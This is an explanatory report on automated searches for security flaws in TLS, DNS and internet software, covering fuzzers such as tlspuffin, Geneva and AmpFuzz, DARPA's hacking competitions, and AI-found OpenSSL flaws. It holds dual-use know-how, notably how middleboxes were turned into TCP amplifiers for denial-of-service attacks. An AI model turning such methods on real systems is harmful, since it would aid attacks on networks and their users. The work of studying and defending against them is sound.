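Tests of OpenSSL, LibreSSL and wolfSSL (the present name of CyaSSL) turned up seven vulnerabilities. Three were already known: a way to crash OpenSSL servers and two ways to log in to wolfSSL servers without proving one's identity. The four new ones were all in wolfSSL, which is common in embedded devices:

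- a flaw that crashed clients;
- a flaw that crashed servers that reused a connection's data in a particular way;
- a buffer overflow in servers, which might have let an attacker run code, though nobody confirmed this;
- a buffer over-read in servers, the same class as Heartbleed, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

The team reported the flaws in wolfSSL in August 2022, and its developers had released all the fixes by 28 October, according to *A new method for testing the security of cryptographic protocols* (2023) from Loria, the French laboratory where the work began. Ammann reports in Trail of Bits' *Keeping the wolves out of wolfSSL* that the fuzzer took less than an hour on average to find a flaw.

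Some accounts give five new flaws instead of four. The paper, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, covers only the four from 2022. The project's page, tlspuffin's *TLS Protocol Under FuzzINg*, adds a later one, an information leak that entered the CVE catalogue in 2023.

All four flaws in the paper were memory errors that AddressSanitizer could detect. The identity rules, the more novel half of the oracle, rediscovered the two known bypasses but found nothing new. The gain came from reaching code that other fuzzers did not reach. Similarly, CAT succeeded with route validators mostly because it built records that the validators would not reject outright.

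Ammann and colleagues ran three other protocol fuzzers on a version of wolfSSL with six of the seven flaws, three times each for 24 hours, and none of them found a flaw. Google's OSS-Fuzz service and the seven fuzzers that wolfSSL's developers ran every night had missed them too. Tlspuffin found five of the seven within minutes. For each of the other two, only five of 90 day-long runs found it.

The comparison favours tlspuffin, because it lists only flaws that tlspuffin had found or that the researchers chose as suited to it. The other fuzzers also could not test clients. But when the researchers gave all the fuzzers the same starting inputs and crash detector for four of the flaws, only tlspuffin found them.

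The fuzzers ran similar amounts of code. In one wolfSSL file that deals with the choice of encryption methods, AFLnwe covered 48.6% of the lines and tlspuffin only 28.7%. AFLnwe and the other rivals to tlspuffin could switch on many features by flipping bits in the first message, but could seldom use them afterwards. The attack on OpenSSL servers ran only about 120 lines that the normal starting connections did not, or 0.1% of the code. Coverage is therefore a poor guide to whether a fuzzer has come close to a flaw of this type.

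Tlspuffin found no new flaws in OpenSSL, which is mild evidence in OpenSSL's favour. But the tool supported only three of the 37 encryption methods that the researchers counted for TLS 1.2, and three of five for TLS 1.3, so large parts of OpenSSL went untested. People using AI found new flaws in OpenSSL in 2025 and 2026.

In *DDYF*, Gouville, Hirschi and Kremer (2026) have since replaced the hand-written rules, which take a lot of work to write and never cover everything, with a comparison between libraries. The new version found many departures from the standards in OpenSSL, BoringSSL, wolfSSL and LibreSSL. As with DNS servers, many of these may be harmless.

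### Planted flaws in Mbed TLS

A fuzzer may find nothing because the program is sound or because the fuzzer is weak. In *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Lenaerts (2026) tried to tell these apart by planting flaws. Mbed TLS, formerly PolarSSL, runs on many small devices, and the Dutch government's version of OpenVPN uses it in place of OpenSSL.

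Lenaerts adapted tlspuffin to the library, inserted one flaw at a time, and ran the fuzzer until it found something or reached about three million tests.

| Planted flaws | Number | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 9 | 9 |
| Logic errors | 5 | 1 |
| Imitations of the memory flaws in the original study | 5 | 4 |
| Timing leak and race condition | 2 | 0 |

The fuzzer usually found memory errors within a few thousand tests. It caught one only after Lenaerts added a second detector, because AddressSanitizer does not recognise that type of error. In another trial it missed an obvious overflow until Lenaerts changed the compiler's settings, because the compiler had not put the necessary checks around that memory.

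The fuzzer did much worse with logic errors. It missed two entirely, and both were copies of the wolfSSL authentication bypasses, which the original tool had rediscovered. In two more cases it raised an alarm, but for the wrong reason. The rules sometimes treated two separate connections as one and reported that the two sides disagreed. They also required a server to choose the first encryption method that both sides support, which the standard does not. Lenaerts had to switch off the faulty rules before the fuzzer could find the one logic error it caught.

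Lenaerts then ran just over seven million tests on the unaltered library. The fuzzer reached 30.5% of the code's branches and found no flaws. It reported three timeouts, but none happened again on a second try. These results are decent evidence that the code it reached is free of the common memory errors, but hardly any evidence that it is free of authentication bypasses, since the same set-up had just missed two.

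### Attacks on the design

Some of the best-known attacks on TLS exploit the protocol's design, especially its support for old versions and weak options. People found these by studying the protocol, except for FREAK, which also needed a flaw in the code and was found through the message-order tests.

- POODLE (2014) pushed a connection back to SSL 3.0, a version from the 1990s, and exploited its weak checks to recover secrets such as login cookies.
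- FREAK (2015) made clients accept weak keys of the RSA type.
- Logjam (2015) did much the same to another way of agreeing keys, Diffie-Hellman, and needed no coding mistake, only clients that accepted weak settings.
- DROWN (2016) used a server's support for the even older SSL 2.0 to decrypt modern connections protected by the same key.

POODLE, Logjam and DROWN, like KeyTrap, would have been hard for a fuzzer to find because the software was doing what its standard or its settings allowed.

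Formal analysis is better suited to finding design flaws. Earlier versions of TLS had repeatedly needed repairs after release, but researchers analysed TLS 1.3 this way while it was still a draft. Ammann and colleagues note that some early drafts let an attacker bypass authentication completely. The analyses led to corrections before the standard was published. Cas Cremers and colleagues then used Tamarin, a formal analysis program, to check a late draft against its stated security goals.

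Such a proof assumes that the cryptography works perfectly and, like the formal analysis of DNSSEC, does not cover the code. Both of wolfSSL's authentication bypasses were in its TLS 1.3 code, so the protocol's sound design did not protect that library's users. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues have written a TLS library in Rust and proved properties of the code itself, such as the secrecy of messages. Lenaerts reports that the library's speed is competitive. According to Ammann and colleagues, the methods still cannot verify the whole of an older library such as OpenSSL or wolfSSL.

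## Do evolutionary search and reinforcement learning find what simpler fuzzing misses?

Coverage-guided tools such as AFL and mucert are already simple evolutionary searches, so the useful question is what a search gains from a more informative score or from learning which of its choices work.

A search uses a score to choose which inputs to build on and an oracle to decide whether an input has exposed a flaw. AFL scores inputs by whether they reach new code, and its usual oracle is a crash. One measurement can serve as both score and oracle, as in the searches for traffic amplification.

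### Geneva and the middleboxes

In an amplification attack, the attacker sends a small request to a third machine, with the victim's address forged as the sender's. The machine sends its much larger reply to the victim. If a 100-byte request produces a 5,000-byte reply, the amplification factor is 50.

Almost all known attacks of this kind used UDP, which does not check who sent a message. TCP checks by having each side pick a random number that the other must confirm. An attacker who forges the sender's address never sees the reply containing the number, and would guess it correctly about once in 4.3 billion tries.

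*Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification* (Bock, Alaraj and colleagues, August 2021) showed that large amplification over TCP was possible after all. The replies came from middleboxes, devices such as firewalls and national censorship systems that inspect traffic in transit. The two directions of a connection can take different routes, so a middlebox often sees only one of them, and its makers let it act even when packets are missing. Some then send a whole page explaining that the content is blocked.

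The researchers discovered this with Geneva, a genetic algorithm that Bock and others published in 2019 to study ways around censorship. Geneva combines simple operations on packets, such as duplicating or dropping one, into strategies. It tries these against real censors, scores them by whether they get through, and favours the better ones in the next generation. The researchers' summary for APNIC, *Weaponizing middleboxes for TCP reflected amplification* (2021), describes Geneva as a packet-level network fuzzer at its core.

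To adapt the search to its new purpose, the team mainly changed the score to reward large replies instead of evasion. With the most obvious version of this score, the search sometimes collected many small replies from the destination machine. After the team changed what counted as a reply, the search concentrated on middleboxes.

Geneva ran for about 25 minutes against each of 184 addresses with a censoring middlebox on the path. Each run began with 1,000 random strategies and lasted ten generations. The search got a reply for 178 addresses and some amplification for 169. The amplification factor was above 100 for 17 addresses and reached 7,455 for one.

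The team then scanned the whole IPv4 internet and found 386,187 addresses with an amplification factor of at least 100. Some replied endlessly after one or two packets. In some cases the packets were caught in a routing loop, and in others the victim's automatic responses kept triggering the middlebox.

Attackers soon copied the method. Akamai's researchers reported the first such attacks about six months after the paper appeared, according to Vumetric's *Hackers Begin Weaponizing TCP Middlebox Reflection for Amplified DDoS Attacks* (2022). The security company NSFOCUS recorded one against a customer in the Asia-Pacific region, according to its *Research and Analysis of Middlebox-based TCP Reflective Amplification Attacks*.

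It is hard to tell how much evolution contributed to this discovery. The researchers chose the target, the starting traffic and the score, and they did not compare the training with a purely random search. Ten generations may have added a lot or only a little to the 1,000 random strategies.

The weakness is also in middleboxes, not in BGP, DNS or TLS software, although an attacker can aim the traffic at a name server as easily as at any other target. Researchers have also used Geneva on DNS traffic, again to study censors. *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023) reports five new ways past that country's filters, along with several that earlier work had found elsewhere.

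### AmpFuzz

*AmpFuzz* (Krupp, Grishchenko and Rossow, 2022) searched for amplification in the software itself. The fuzzer tested 28 UDP services from Debian Linux and found seven known amplification flaws and six that nobody had reported.

Amplification suits a special-purpose oracle because the server doesn't crash or corrupt its memory, and it often follows its protocol. AmpFuzz compares the size of each request with the size of the replies, and keeps any input that increases the amplification as well as any that reaches new code.

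Krupp and colleagues switched off that second rule for one-hour runs to test how much it contributed. For some services, coverage alone led to the largest replies, because a new type of request usually also runs new code. The amplification score helped most with two services, memcached and a component of the OpenAFS file system, where a shorter request could get the same reply without reaching new code.

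Both versions used an oracle that measured reply size, so both could detect amplification flaws. The score mainly affected how large an amplification factor the search reached.

The OpenAFS flaw was the most severe of the new ones, with a factor of 4.59 when packet headers are counted. Scans suggested about 16,000 devices had it. The developers confirmed it and said it affected more of their services than the one tested.

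AmpFuzz has few results on DNS. The researchers could not get the tool to work with BIND or Dnsmasq. They tested Knot's name server and Stubby, a small DNS forwarding program, and got replies no larger than the requests. But the programs had no access to outside servers, and the well-known DNS amplification attack needs a real domain with large records.

AmpMap, an earlier tool described by Moon, Yin and colleagues (2021) in *Accurately Measuring Global Risk of Amplification Attacks using AmpMap*, sent requests built from protocol descriptions to live servers. For DNS, its makers supplied ten active domain names. It found large differences between servers running the same protocol, so a count of servers is a poor estimate of the risk. AmpMap could not see the code that a request reached, but it still found amplification because it measured the size of each response relative to the request.

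### Searching for slow inputs

A search can also reward inputs that make a program do more work. Krupp and colleagues review several such tools. SlowFuzz, from 2017, counts how many blocks of code each input runs and builds on the inputs with the highest counts. A tool based on AFL improved on its results the same year. In 2020, William Blair and colleagues tested individual Java functions instead of whole programs and found previously unknown slow cases.

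These tools look for the type of flaw that later became well known in DNS through KeyTrap, but they did not lead to KeyTrap's discovery. ResolverFuzz and CAT measured load or time only to flag problems, and did not use the measurements to steer later tests towards inputs that took more work to process. That was enough to expose such flaws in DNS resolvers and route validators. Nobody has shown how many more a search that maximised load would have found.

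### How much reinforcement learning has reached these protocols

*An Autonomic Testing Framework for IPv6 Configuration Protocols*, by Becker, Abdelnur and colleagues, used reinforcement learning around 2010 to fuzz the protocols that configure IPv6 addresses. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) described fuzzing in general as a learning problem and reported better results than random fuzzing.

Most later work studied other targets. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to security. Ten concern fuzzing and web security. Judging by their titles, these ten deal with web applications, compilers, JavaScript interpreters, Android apps and similar targets, and none with BGP, DNS or TLS. *CLUTCH CONTROL* (Foley, Maffeis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list that adds timing leaks in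 processor caches. *R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language models as fuzzers, but for compilers, interpreters and databases.

Researchers have applied machine learning to BGP to spot bad routes. *Enhancing BGP Security by Understanding BGP's Language with LLMs* (2025), for example, tests a detector on a route leak from Vodafone India in April 2021. Such a detector helps operators notice an incident but does not search router software for flaws.

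The closest case is a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada. Watkins (2026) added learning to AFLNet, a version of the fuzzer AFL for network servers, and tried it on five programs, including the DNS program Dnsmasq. The fuzzer learns which alterations work best on a given server, with code coverage as the reward. It therefore aims to reach more of Dnsmasq's code, not to recognise a new kind of flaw.

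Researchers have thus published little on using reinforcement learning to find flaws in the three protocols. The review by McFadden and colleagues left out simpler forms of reinforcement learning and papers with little impact, so it may omit some small studies. Companies and governments may also have unpublished tools.

Published results in other areas also need some caution. McFadden and colleagues checked papers for 11 common methodological mistakes and found an average of 5.8 per paper. In 71.2% of the papers there was no clear evidence that the program had finished learning, and 66.7% neglected variation between runs.

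### Learned fuzzers against ordinary ones

Much of the learning in fuzzers is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide money between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) treats a fuzzer's choice of which input to alter next as this kind of problem.

A server's response to a message depends on the messages before it, so a fuzzer has to choose which point in a conversation to start from. *State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact* (Liu, Pham and colleagues, 2021) compared three rules that the fuzzer AFLNet offers for this choice, using six network servers, including OpenSSL. The rules were to choose at random, take turns, or favour points that look promising. In 24-hour tests, each repeated five times, the three rules covered nearly the same amount of code on each server, within 1.2%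 of each other.

The researchers then built a more principled method from Monte Carlo tree search, which also helped programs play Go. It gives each starting point the value

D/S + ρ√(2 ln P / S),

where S is how often the fuzzer has chosen that point, D is how many new reactions it found from there, P is how often it has chosen the point before it in the conversation, and ρ is a weight. The first term favours points that have paid off, and the second favours points that the fuzzer has hardly tried.

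Suppose ρ is 1 and the fuzzer has only two points to choose from. It has tried the first 100 times with 10 discoveries and the second 4 times with none, so P is 104. The first point scores about 0.40 and the second about 1.52, so the fuzzer tries the second next. If it keeps finding nothing there, it returns to the first after the second has had nearly 60 tries in total.

In a part of an FTP server that suited it, the new method at least doubled the chance of reaching each of ten hard-to-reach pieces of code. Over whole programs, it covered about as much code as the best existing rule on five of the six servers, including OpenSSL, and its largest gain was below 2.5%. On the sixth, OpenSSH, it covered 22% less.

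Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. OpenSSH gave a new reaction to fewer than 1.2% of the method's attempts, compared with about half on one of the FTP servers, so the search had little to learn from. Network fuzzing is also slow. The fuzzer ran about 20 tests a second, hundreds of times fewer than on programs that simply read a file.

*MultiFuzz* (2025) replaces such rules with a group of cooperating language models. Over three runs it covered an average of 2,940 branches of code, 2.8% more than AFLNet and 0.9% more than ChatAFL, an earlier fuzzer that also uses a language model. The gain over AFLNet is small but appeared in every run. The gain over ChatAFL is about 27 branches and may well be chance, since ChatAFL's own results varied by 148 branches from run to run.

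MultiFuzz ran nearly the same code as AFLNet but went through 94.5% more changes of server state, so it explored many more orders of messages. That might matter for TLS, where tlspuffin found flaws in wolfSSL that fuzzers with better coverage had missed. But like code coverage, the number of state changes doesn't measure how many flaws a fuzzer finds.

Neither comparison shows a new class of flaw. Both studies measured how much of a program the fuzzer explored, and a fuzzer that relies on crashes to detect flaws will still report only crashes, even if it explores more.

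### The oracle and the algorithm

The evidence so far suggests that a new oracle changes the class of flaw a search finds more than a new algorithm does. Cartwright-Cox's check for lost sessions in routers and ResolverFuzz's comparisons of DNS caches both exposed flaws that a crash detector would miss, and ResolverFuzz did so without tracking which code its tests reached. In AmpFuzz, plain coverage guidance often did as well as the special score, as long as the replies were measured. Geneva is further evidence, since its algorithm, built for one purpose, found a different class of weakness after its developers changed little more than the score.

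Some results count against a simple version of this rule. CAT's feedback for each record and the messages tlspuffin could build exposed flaws that other searches missed even when they used the same oracle. These flaws were harder to reach, though mostly of familiar kinds.

*SemFuzz*, which uses a language model to derive tests from the standards, found ten real vulnerabilities in seven protocol implementations, while the best competing tool found five. Its oracle, which decides whether a test has exposed a flaw, is also unusual, but after removing parts of the tool to compare results, the researchers credited the test generator with eight of the ten. Changing the language model made little difference.

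Authentication bypasses like the two in wolfSSL are the clearest limit on the rule. To find one, a fuzzer must produce the right sequence of messages and have a rule about identity that flags the result. Even a fuzzer with both can miss such a flaw, as Lenaerts's tests on Mbed TLS showed.

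## What have automated hacking competitions shown?

Competition organisers can plant flaws in a program, as Lenaerts did with Mbed TLS, and count how many each system finds and misses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two largest competitions of this kind: the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

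Programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge had to find flaws in software they had never seen, repair their own copies and attack their opponents' copies without human help. The 28 teams in the qualifying round of June 2015 found flaws in more than 99 of 131 test programs, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) by LegitBS, which organised the main hacking contest for people at the DEF CON security conference. Seven teams reached the final, which DARPA (2016) called the first all-machine hacking tournament. It took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and lasted more than eight hours.

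The targets were much simpler than real software. They ran on an operating system built for the contest, could not open files, and always responded the same way to the same input. A machine could prove it had found a flaw by taking control of part of the processor or by reading memory that was meant to be private. The contest therefore counted leaks like Heartbleed, which crash detectors tend to miss.

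The organisers modelled some targets on famous flaws. Dark Reading's *Team with Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that six of the seven machines patched an imitation of Heartbleed, but only one demonstrated the flaw. Six patched an imitation of the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003, and six demonstrated it. The machines needed only minutes. More machines may have patched the Heartbleed imitation than demonstrated it because general-purpose repairs, such as extra memory checks, can block a flaw that a machine cannot demonstrate.

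Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize even though it did nothing for about the last 30 of the 96 rounds. According to *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), it was taking too long to receive data. It may have won anyway partly because replacing a program took it out of service for a round, so a machine that left its software alone avoided some losses.

### Mayhem against people

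DEF CON's organisers then invited Mayhem to play against 14 human teams for about 48 hours, in a contest with the same format. Mike Walker, who managed the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted Mayhem would come last, and it did, with 72,047 points. The human team just above it scored 73,368 and the winners scored 113,555. LegitBS notes that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at many points.

In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, members of the Mayhem team blame technical problems for part of the result. They add that the machine contest had about a hundred targets, mostly easy or medium, while the human contest had perhaps a dozen harder ones. A machine's speed helps more when there are many easy targets. According to a harsher assessment in lecture slides from the 2017 ISSISP summer school, the machines missed many vulnerabilities and human teams beat them easily.

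This result is ten years old and predates the use of language models in such systems, so it is a poor guide to how machines would do against people now. The AI Cyber Challenge had no human teams to compare the machines with.

### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

For its second competition, DARPA used real open-source programs written in C and Java, and the organisers inserted flaws into copies of them. Daniel Stenberg's *AIxCC curl details* (2025) examines how they did this in curl, the data-transfer program he leads. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) is the fullest account of the competition. It explains that most of the flaws were new but modelled on old ones, because a language model might have seen published flaws during training.

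The competitors were again fully automatic. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), says the rules prohibited human interaction. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, adds that the systems had no internet access during the rounds, except to approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build themselves.

Each task asked a system either to search a whole program or to check a recent change to one. It could earn four kinds of points:

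- 1 to 2 points for an input that demonstrated a flaw;
- 3 to 6 points for a patch that removed a flaw and kept the program working;
- 0.5 to 1 point for judging correctly whether another tool's warning was genuine;
- up to 7 points for a bundle that linked these items correctly, with a loss of up to 7 for a wrong link.

The first three kinds lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. Inaccurate submissions also reduced a system's total for the task, by 6% if half of its submissions were wrong and by 13% if 60% were wrong. These reductions match the fourth power of the error rate (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 and 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), so an error rate of 10% barely reduced the total.

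### From the semi-final to the final

In the semi-final of August 2024, nearly 40 systems searched five programs for flaws: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, and the Java programs Jenkins and Apache Tika (DARPA, 2024). Seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final, which ran for about 143 hours in August 2025.

| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
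| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The final had 63 planted flaws, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced that there were 70 and that teams found 77% of them, and many reports give those figures.

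Sources also differ on the number of programs. Slides by Carney, the competition's manager, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* list 28 code repositories and 53 challenges, while Zhang, Park and colleagues list 24 and 48. Both are right, because the larger count includes five challenges that had no test drivers and so did not count towards the scores. Four of those five came from repositories that the organisers used for no other challenge.

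The rise from 37% to 86% overstates how much the systems improved, because the tasks changed too. The final used projects already set up for Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which spared the teams much engineering work. The organisers also made some flaws easy to find so that those tasks would test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

The teams also found real flaws. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, six in C programs and 12 in Java. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. The teams patched 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, ten in C and 15 in Java, with 12 patched. Many of the Java flaws let an input use up the program's memory or call stack, which can disrupt a server but is much less serious than a break-in.

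### What $152 bought

DARPA put the average cost of computing and language models at about $152 per completed task. Each team's successful proofs, patches, warning assessments and bundles counted as separate tasks, even when several teams succeeded with the same flaw.

Carney gives the total spending in the final as $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws counted at the time (54 planted and 18 real), which is cheap compared with the largest rewards companies pay for reports of serious flaws. But the total excludes the cost of two years of engineering by seven teams and of checking the results. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, brought in outside specialists to verify the real flaws and report them to the maintainers.

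### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4 and Theori 210.7. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the fact that Team Atlanta's system kept running.

Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but both stopped gaining much midway through the competition. The most likely cause was Wireshark, a large program for inspecting network traffic, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and its system never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patching points to a bug in the code that submitted its answers.

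Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because of accuracy penalties. Theori had more points before penalties, but only 31.7% of its patches were correct, and it lost 16.3 points.

The totals are therefore a poor measure of how well each system could find flaws. Several of the people who produced the analysis also had an interest in the result, because they belonged to Team Atlanta. Others came from two rival teams and the company that organised the contest, as Zhang, Park and colleagues disclose. The scores and logs come from the organisers' database, so the analysis is more reliable on which systems stopped working than in its praise for the winner's design.

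### How much ordinary fuzzing could find

To separate the effect of fuzzing from that of language models, the researchers ran standard fuzzers in parallel on the planted flaws, with resources estimated to match the contest's. They did this three times and combined the results.

| | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the teams' systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
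| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing reached over half of the flaws, and three quarters of those in C. Since the teams found 54, they must have missed two that plain fuzzing could find. The researchers blame practical obstacles for such misses. For example, some flaws crashed the program only on a repeated run, but the systems tested the input once and discarded it.

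The result of the team 42-b3yond-6ug supports the high figure for C. The team built its search around fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for supporting jobs such as writing initial inputs. It spent about $1,100 on the models, compared with the winner's $29,400, but scored 49.1 points for finding flaws in C, close to the winner's 52.6. In Java it did worse than four other teams.

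Zhang, Park and colleagues credit language models with finding most of the 22 extra flaws. Their best evidence comes from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, whose system used only parallel fuzzing and language models and found several flaws that the plain fuzzers missed. Crediting the language models is a reasonable inference, but nobody reran the systems without them to check.

The models helped in three situations. Some flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a particular structure inside a PDF file, which random changes almost never produce. Others lay behind a condition that gives a fuzzer no feedback when an input partly meets it, like the three-byte comparison in a single step. A model can read the condition in the source code and work out what satisfies it. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task concerned a recent change, which narrowed the search.

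Knowing which code has changed also helps find flaws in live software. Developers can check every change before release, and anyone else can read changes to open-source programs once they are public. These programs include most of the popular DNS resolvers, route validators and TLS libraries. But recent changes don't show where to look for a flaw that has been in the code for ten years.

Team Atlanta used both AI and traditional tools. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, told The Record that giving up on traditional tools "is not the way to go" (*DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition at DEF CON*, 2025).

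### What the systems missed

Two of the seven flaws that nobody found were in curl. Reaching them required data that had been encrypted or put through similar calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong. Encryption also stopped ordinary fuzzers from testing deeper parts of TLS, until tlspuffin did the calculations itself. The contest used models from 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, so this obstacle may already be smaller.

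The systems also missed flaws that involved slow inputs and excessive memory use. Six flaws of this type shared one test driver in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. Once a fuzzer triggered the easiest one, the program kept stalling there and the search could not get further. Stalls also leave little information about where they occurred, so the systems struggled to tell them apart. This is a concern for DNS, where KeyTrap and many older flaws exhaust the server's resources without crashing it.

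Patches were harder to judge than findings. The researchers gave the planted flaws to two coding agents, one of them taken from the winning system, and read the patches that passed every automatic check. One agent got 26 of its 57 patches wrong, and the other got 20 of 53 wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges. The finalists mostly did better. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, as were 79% of those from Trail of Bits.

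A patch that stops a crash in a route validator or certificate checker by accepting bad records would be worse than the original flaw, and it would pass a test that looks only for crashes. A patch that causes a wrong colour in an image does much less harm.

### Which targets were internet software

About half of the planted flaws in the final were in programs that handle network traffic or include a networking component.

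| Program | What it does | Planted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Wireshark | displays recorded network traffic | 12 |
| curl | transfers files and web pages | 6 |
| shadowsocks-libev | encrypts traffic and relays it | 5 |
| systemd | runs Linux system services, including a DNS resolver | 4 |
| Mongoose | adds a web server to small devices | 3 |
| FreeRDP | controls a computer remotely | 2 |
| nDPI | identifies types of traffic | 0 |
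| OpenSSL | provides TLS and cryptography | 0 |

The contest included no BGP router software, route validator or dedicated DNS server. Wireshark can read BGP, DNS and TLS messages, but it only displays them, so a flaw there endangers the engineer who opens a recording of network traffic, not the router. One of the flaws planted in Wireshark involved a protocol for industrial cameras. All five flaws in shadowsocks-libev repeated one mistake in code that reads a general data format, so they did not test the program's encryption.

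OpenSSL, the only dedicated TLS library, had no planted flaws and was included only so that systems could search it for real ones. None of the 25 real flaws was in OpenSSL. This is weak evidence that it had few flaws that systems of 2025 could find within a few days, but people using AI have since found new ones there.

The planted flaws belonged to 34 classes. Most were memory errors, excessive use of resources, or flaws that let an input make a program run a command or open a file it should not. None involved a bypassed login, a forged signature or a faulty certificate check. The Java tests could find more than crashes, because their detectors also flag inputs that reach a forbidden file or command. But no detector could have recognised a false route or a forged DNS record, and the organisers planted no flaws that would require such a detector.

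Organisers also cannot plant specification flaws. They plant a flaw by changing a program so that it behaves worse than the original, but a specification flaw is already in the original because the program follows its standard. The contests therefore provide no evidence about how well machines find weaknesses like BGP's trust in its neighbours or the rules behind KeyTrap. They also had no equivalent of a stolen password at a domain registrar.

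### Benchmarks with DNS and TLS programs

Researchers also compare fuzzers on fixed collections of programs, which are more relevant to DNS and TLS than the competitions were. ProFuzzBench, which Roberto Natella and Van-Thuan Pham published in 2021, packages open-source network servers so that different fuzzers can be run under the same conditions. Its targets include OpenSSL and the DNS program Dnsmasq, but no BGP software. It mainly measures how much code and how many protocol states a fuzzer reaches, so a high score does not show that the fuzzer would detect a wrong answer from a server.

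Magma, by Ahmad Hazimeh, Adrian Herrera and Mathias Payer, reinserts real flaws that developers had already fixed into newer versions of programs, including OpenSSL. It records separately whether a fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the flaw. The flaws are more realistic than most planted ones, but their fixes are public, and a language model may have been trained on them. Magma is therefore a fairer test of ordinary fuzzers than of systems that use language models.

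## What changed when language models began to search the code?

A fuzzer learns about a program only by running it, while a system built on a language model can also read the source code. The system looks for a place where the program may not do what its developers intended, writes an input or a small test to check, runs it, and revises its guess if the test doesn't reveal a flaw. Some finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge worked roughly this way in 2025, alongside ordinary fuzzers.

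A search that reads the code can find faults that cause no crash. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's list of flaws in that version, includes a typo that put the wrong certificate into a chain. As a result, a check on replacement root certificates did nothing, yet the function reported success. To catch this, a fuzzer would have needed a rule about which root certificates to reject, but a careful reader can see that the code uses the wrong variable.

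Attackers can also use language models to find flaws. TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg* reports that Google caught hackers who had used AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a popular web-based administration tool that let an attacker bypass two-factor login. According to Google, a model can infer what a developer meant to enforce and identify where a hard-coded exception contradicts it.

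The drawback is that a model's claim about a piece of code may be wrong. Anyone can confirm a crash by running the input again, but a model's claim needs a test to back it up.

### The 12 OpenSSL flaws of January

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's developers disclosed 12 flaws. OpenSSL credits all 12 to staff of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. AISLE shares one credit with Hamza of Metadust.

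OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. Only one of the 12, an excessive use of memory, was in the TLS handshake. Another was in a function that some programs call while setting up a connection over QUIC, a newer transport protocol with TLS built in. The other ten had little to do with connections:

- four were in the code for PKCS#12, a file format for storing private keys;
- two were in the code for signed and encrypted messages;
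- the rest were in time stamps, a command-line tool, the buffering of output, and an encryption mode that TLS does not use.

The flaw rated High was a buffer overflow in the code for CMS, a message format used in encrypted email. An attacker did not need a key and might have been able to run code on the victim's machine. Web servers do not normally read such messages. The validators Fort and rpki-client use OpenSSL to parse RPKI records, which are also in CMS format, but the flaw probably did not affect them because those records use the signed form of CMS and the flaw was in the encrypted form.

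Years of continuous fuzzing had missed these flaws, some of which were very old. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort (2026), an AISLE researcher, dates three of them to between 1998 and 2000. OpenSSL's version records fit these dates, since three of the 12 flaws affect version 1.0.2, the oldest release its developers still check. Seven affect version 1.1.1, which came out in 2018.

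Ten of the 12 flaws were memory errors, crashes or excessive memory use, which a fuzzer can detect once it reaches them. The other two gave wrong results without any of these signs. One of them made a command-line tool sign only the first part of a large file while reporting success. AISLE's advantage in January therefore seems to have come mostly from looking at code that fuzzers had tested poorly, and only occasionally from recognising a new kind of fault.

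### Who found what in April

OpenSSL published seven more flaws on 7 April, and Fort claims five of them for AISLE. The advisory from OpenSSL (2026) credits AISLE on five, but its report dates show that AISLE was first on three. Five other people or teams had reported the fourth before AISLE did, and two had reported the fifth.

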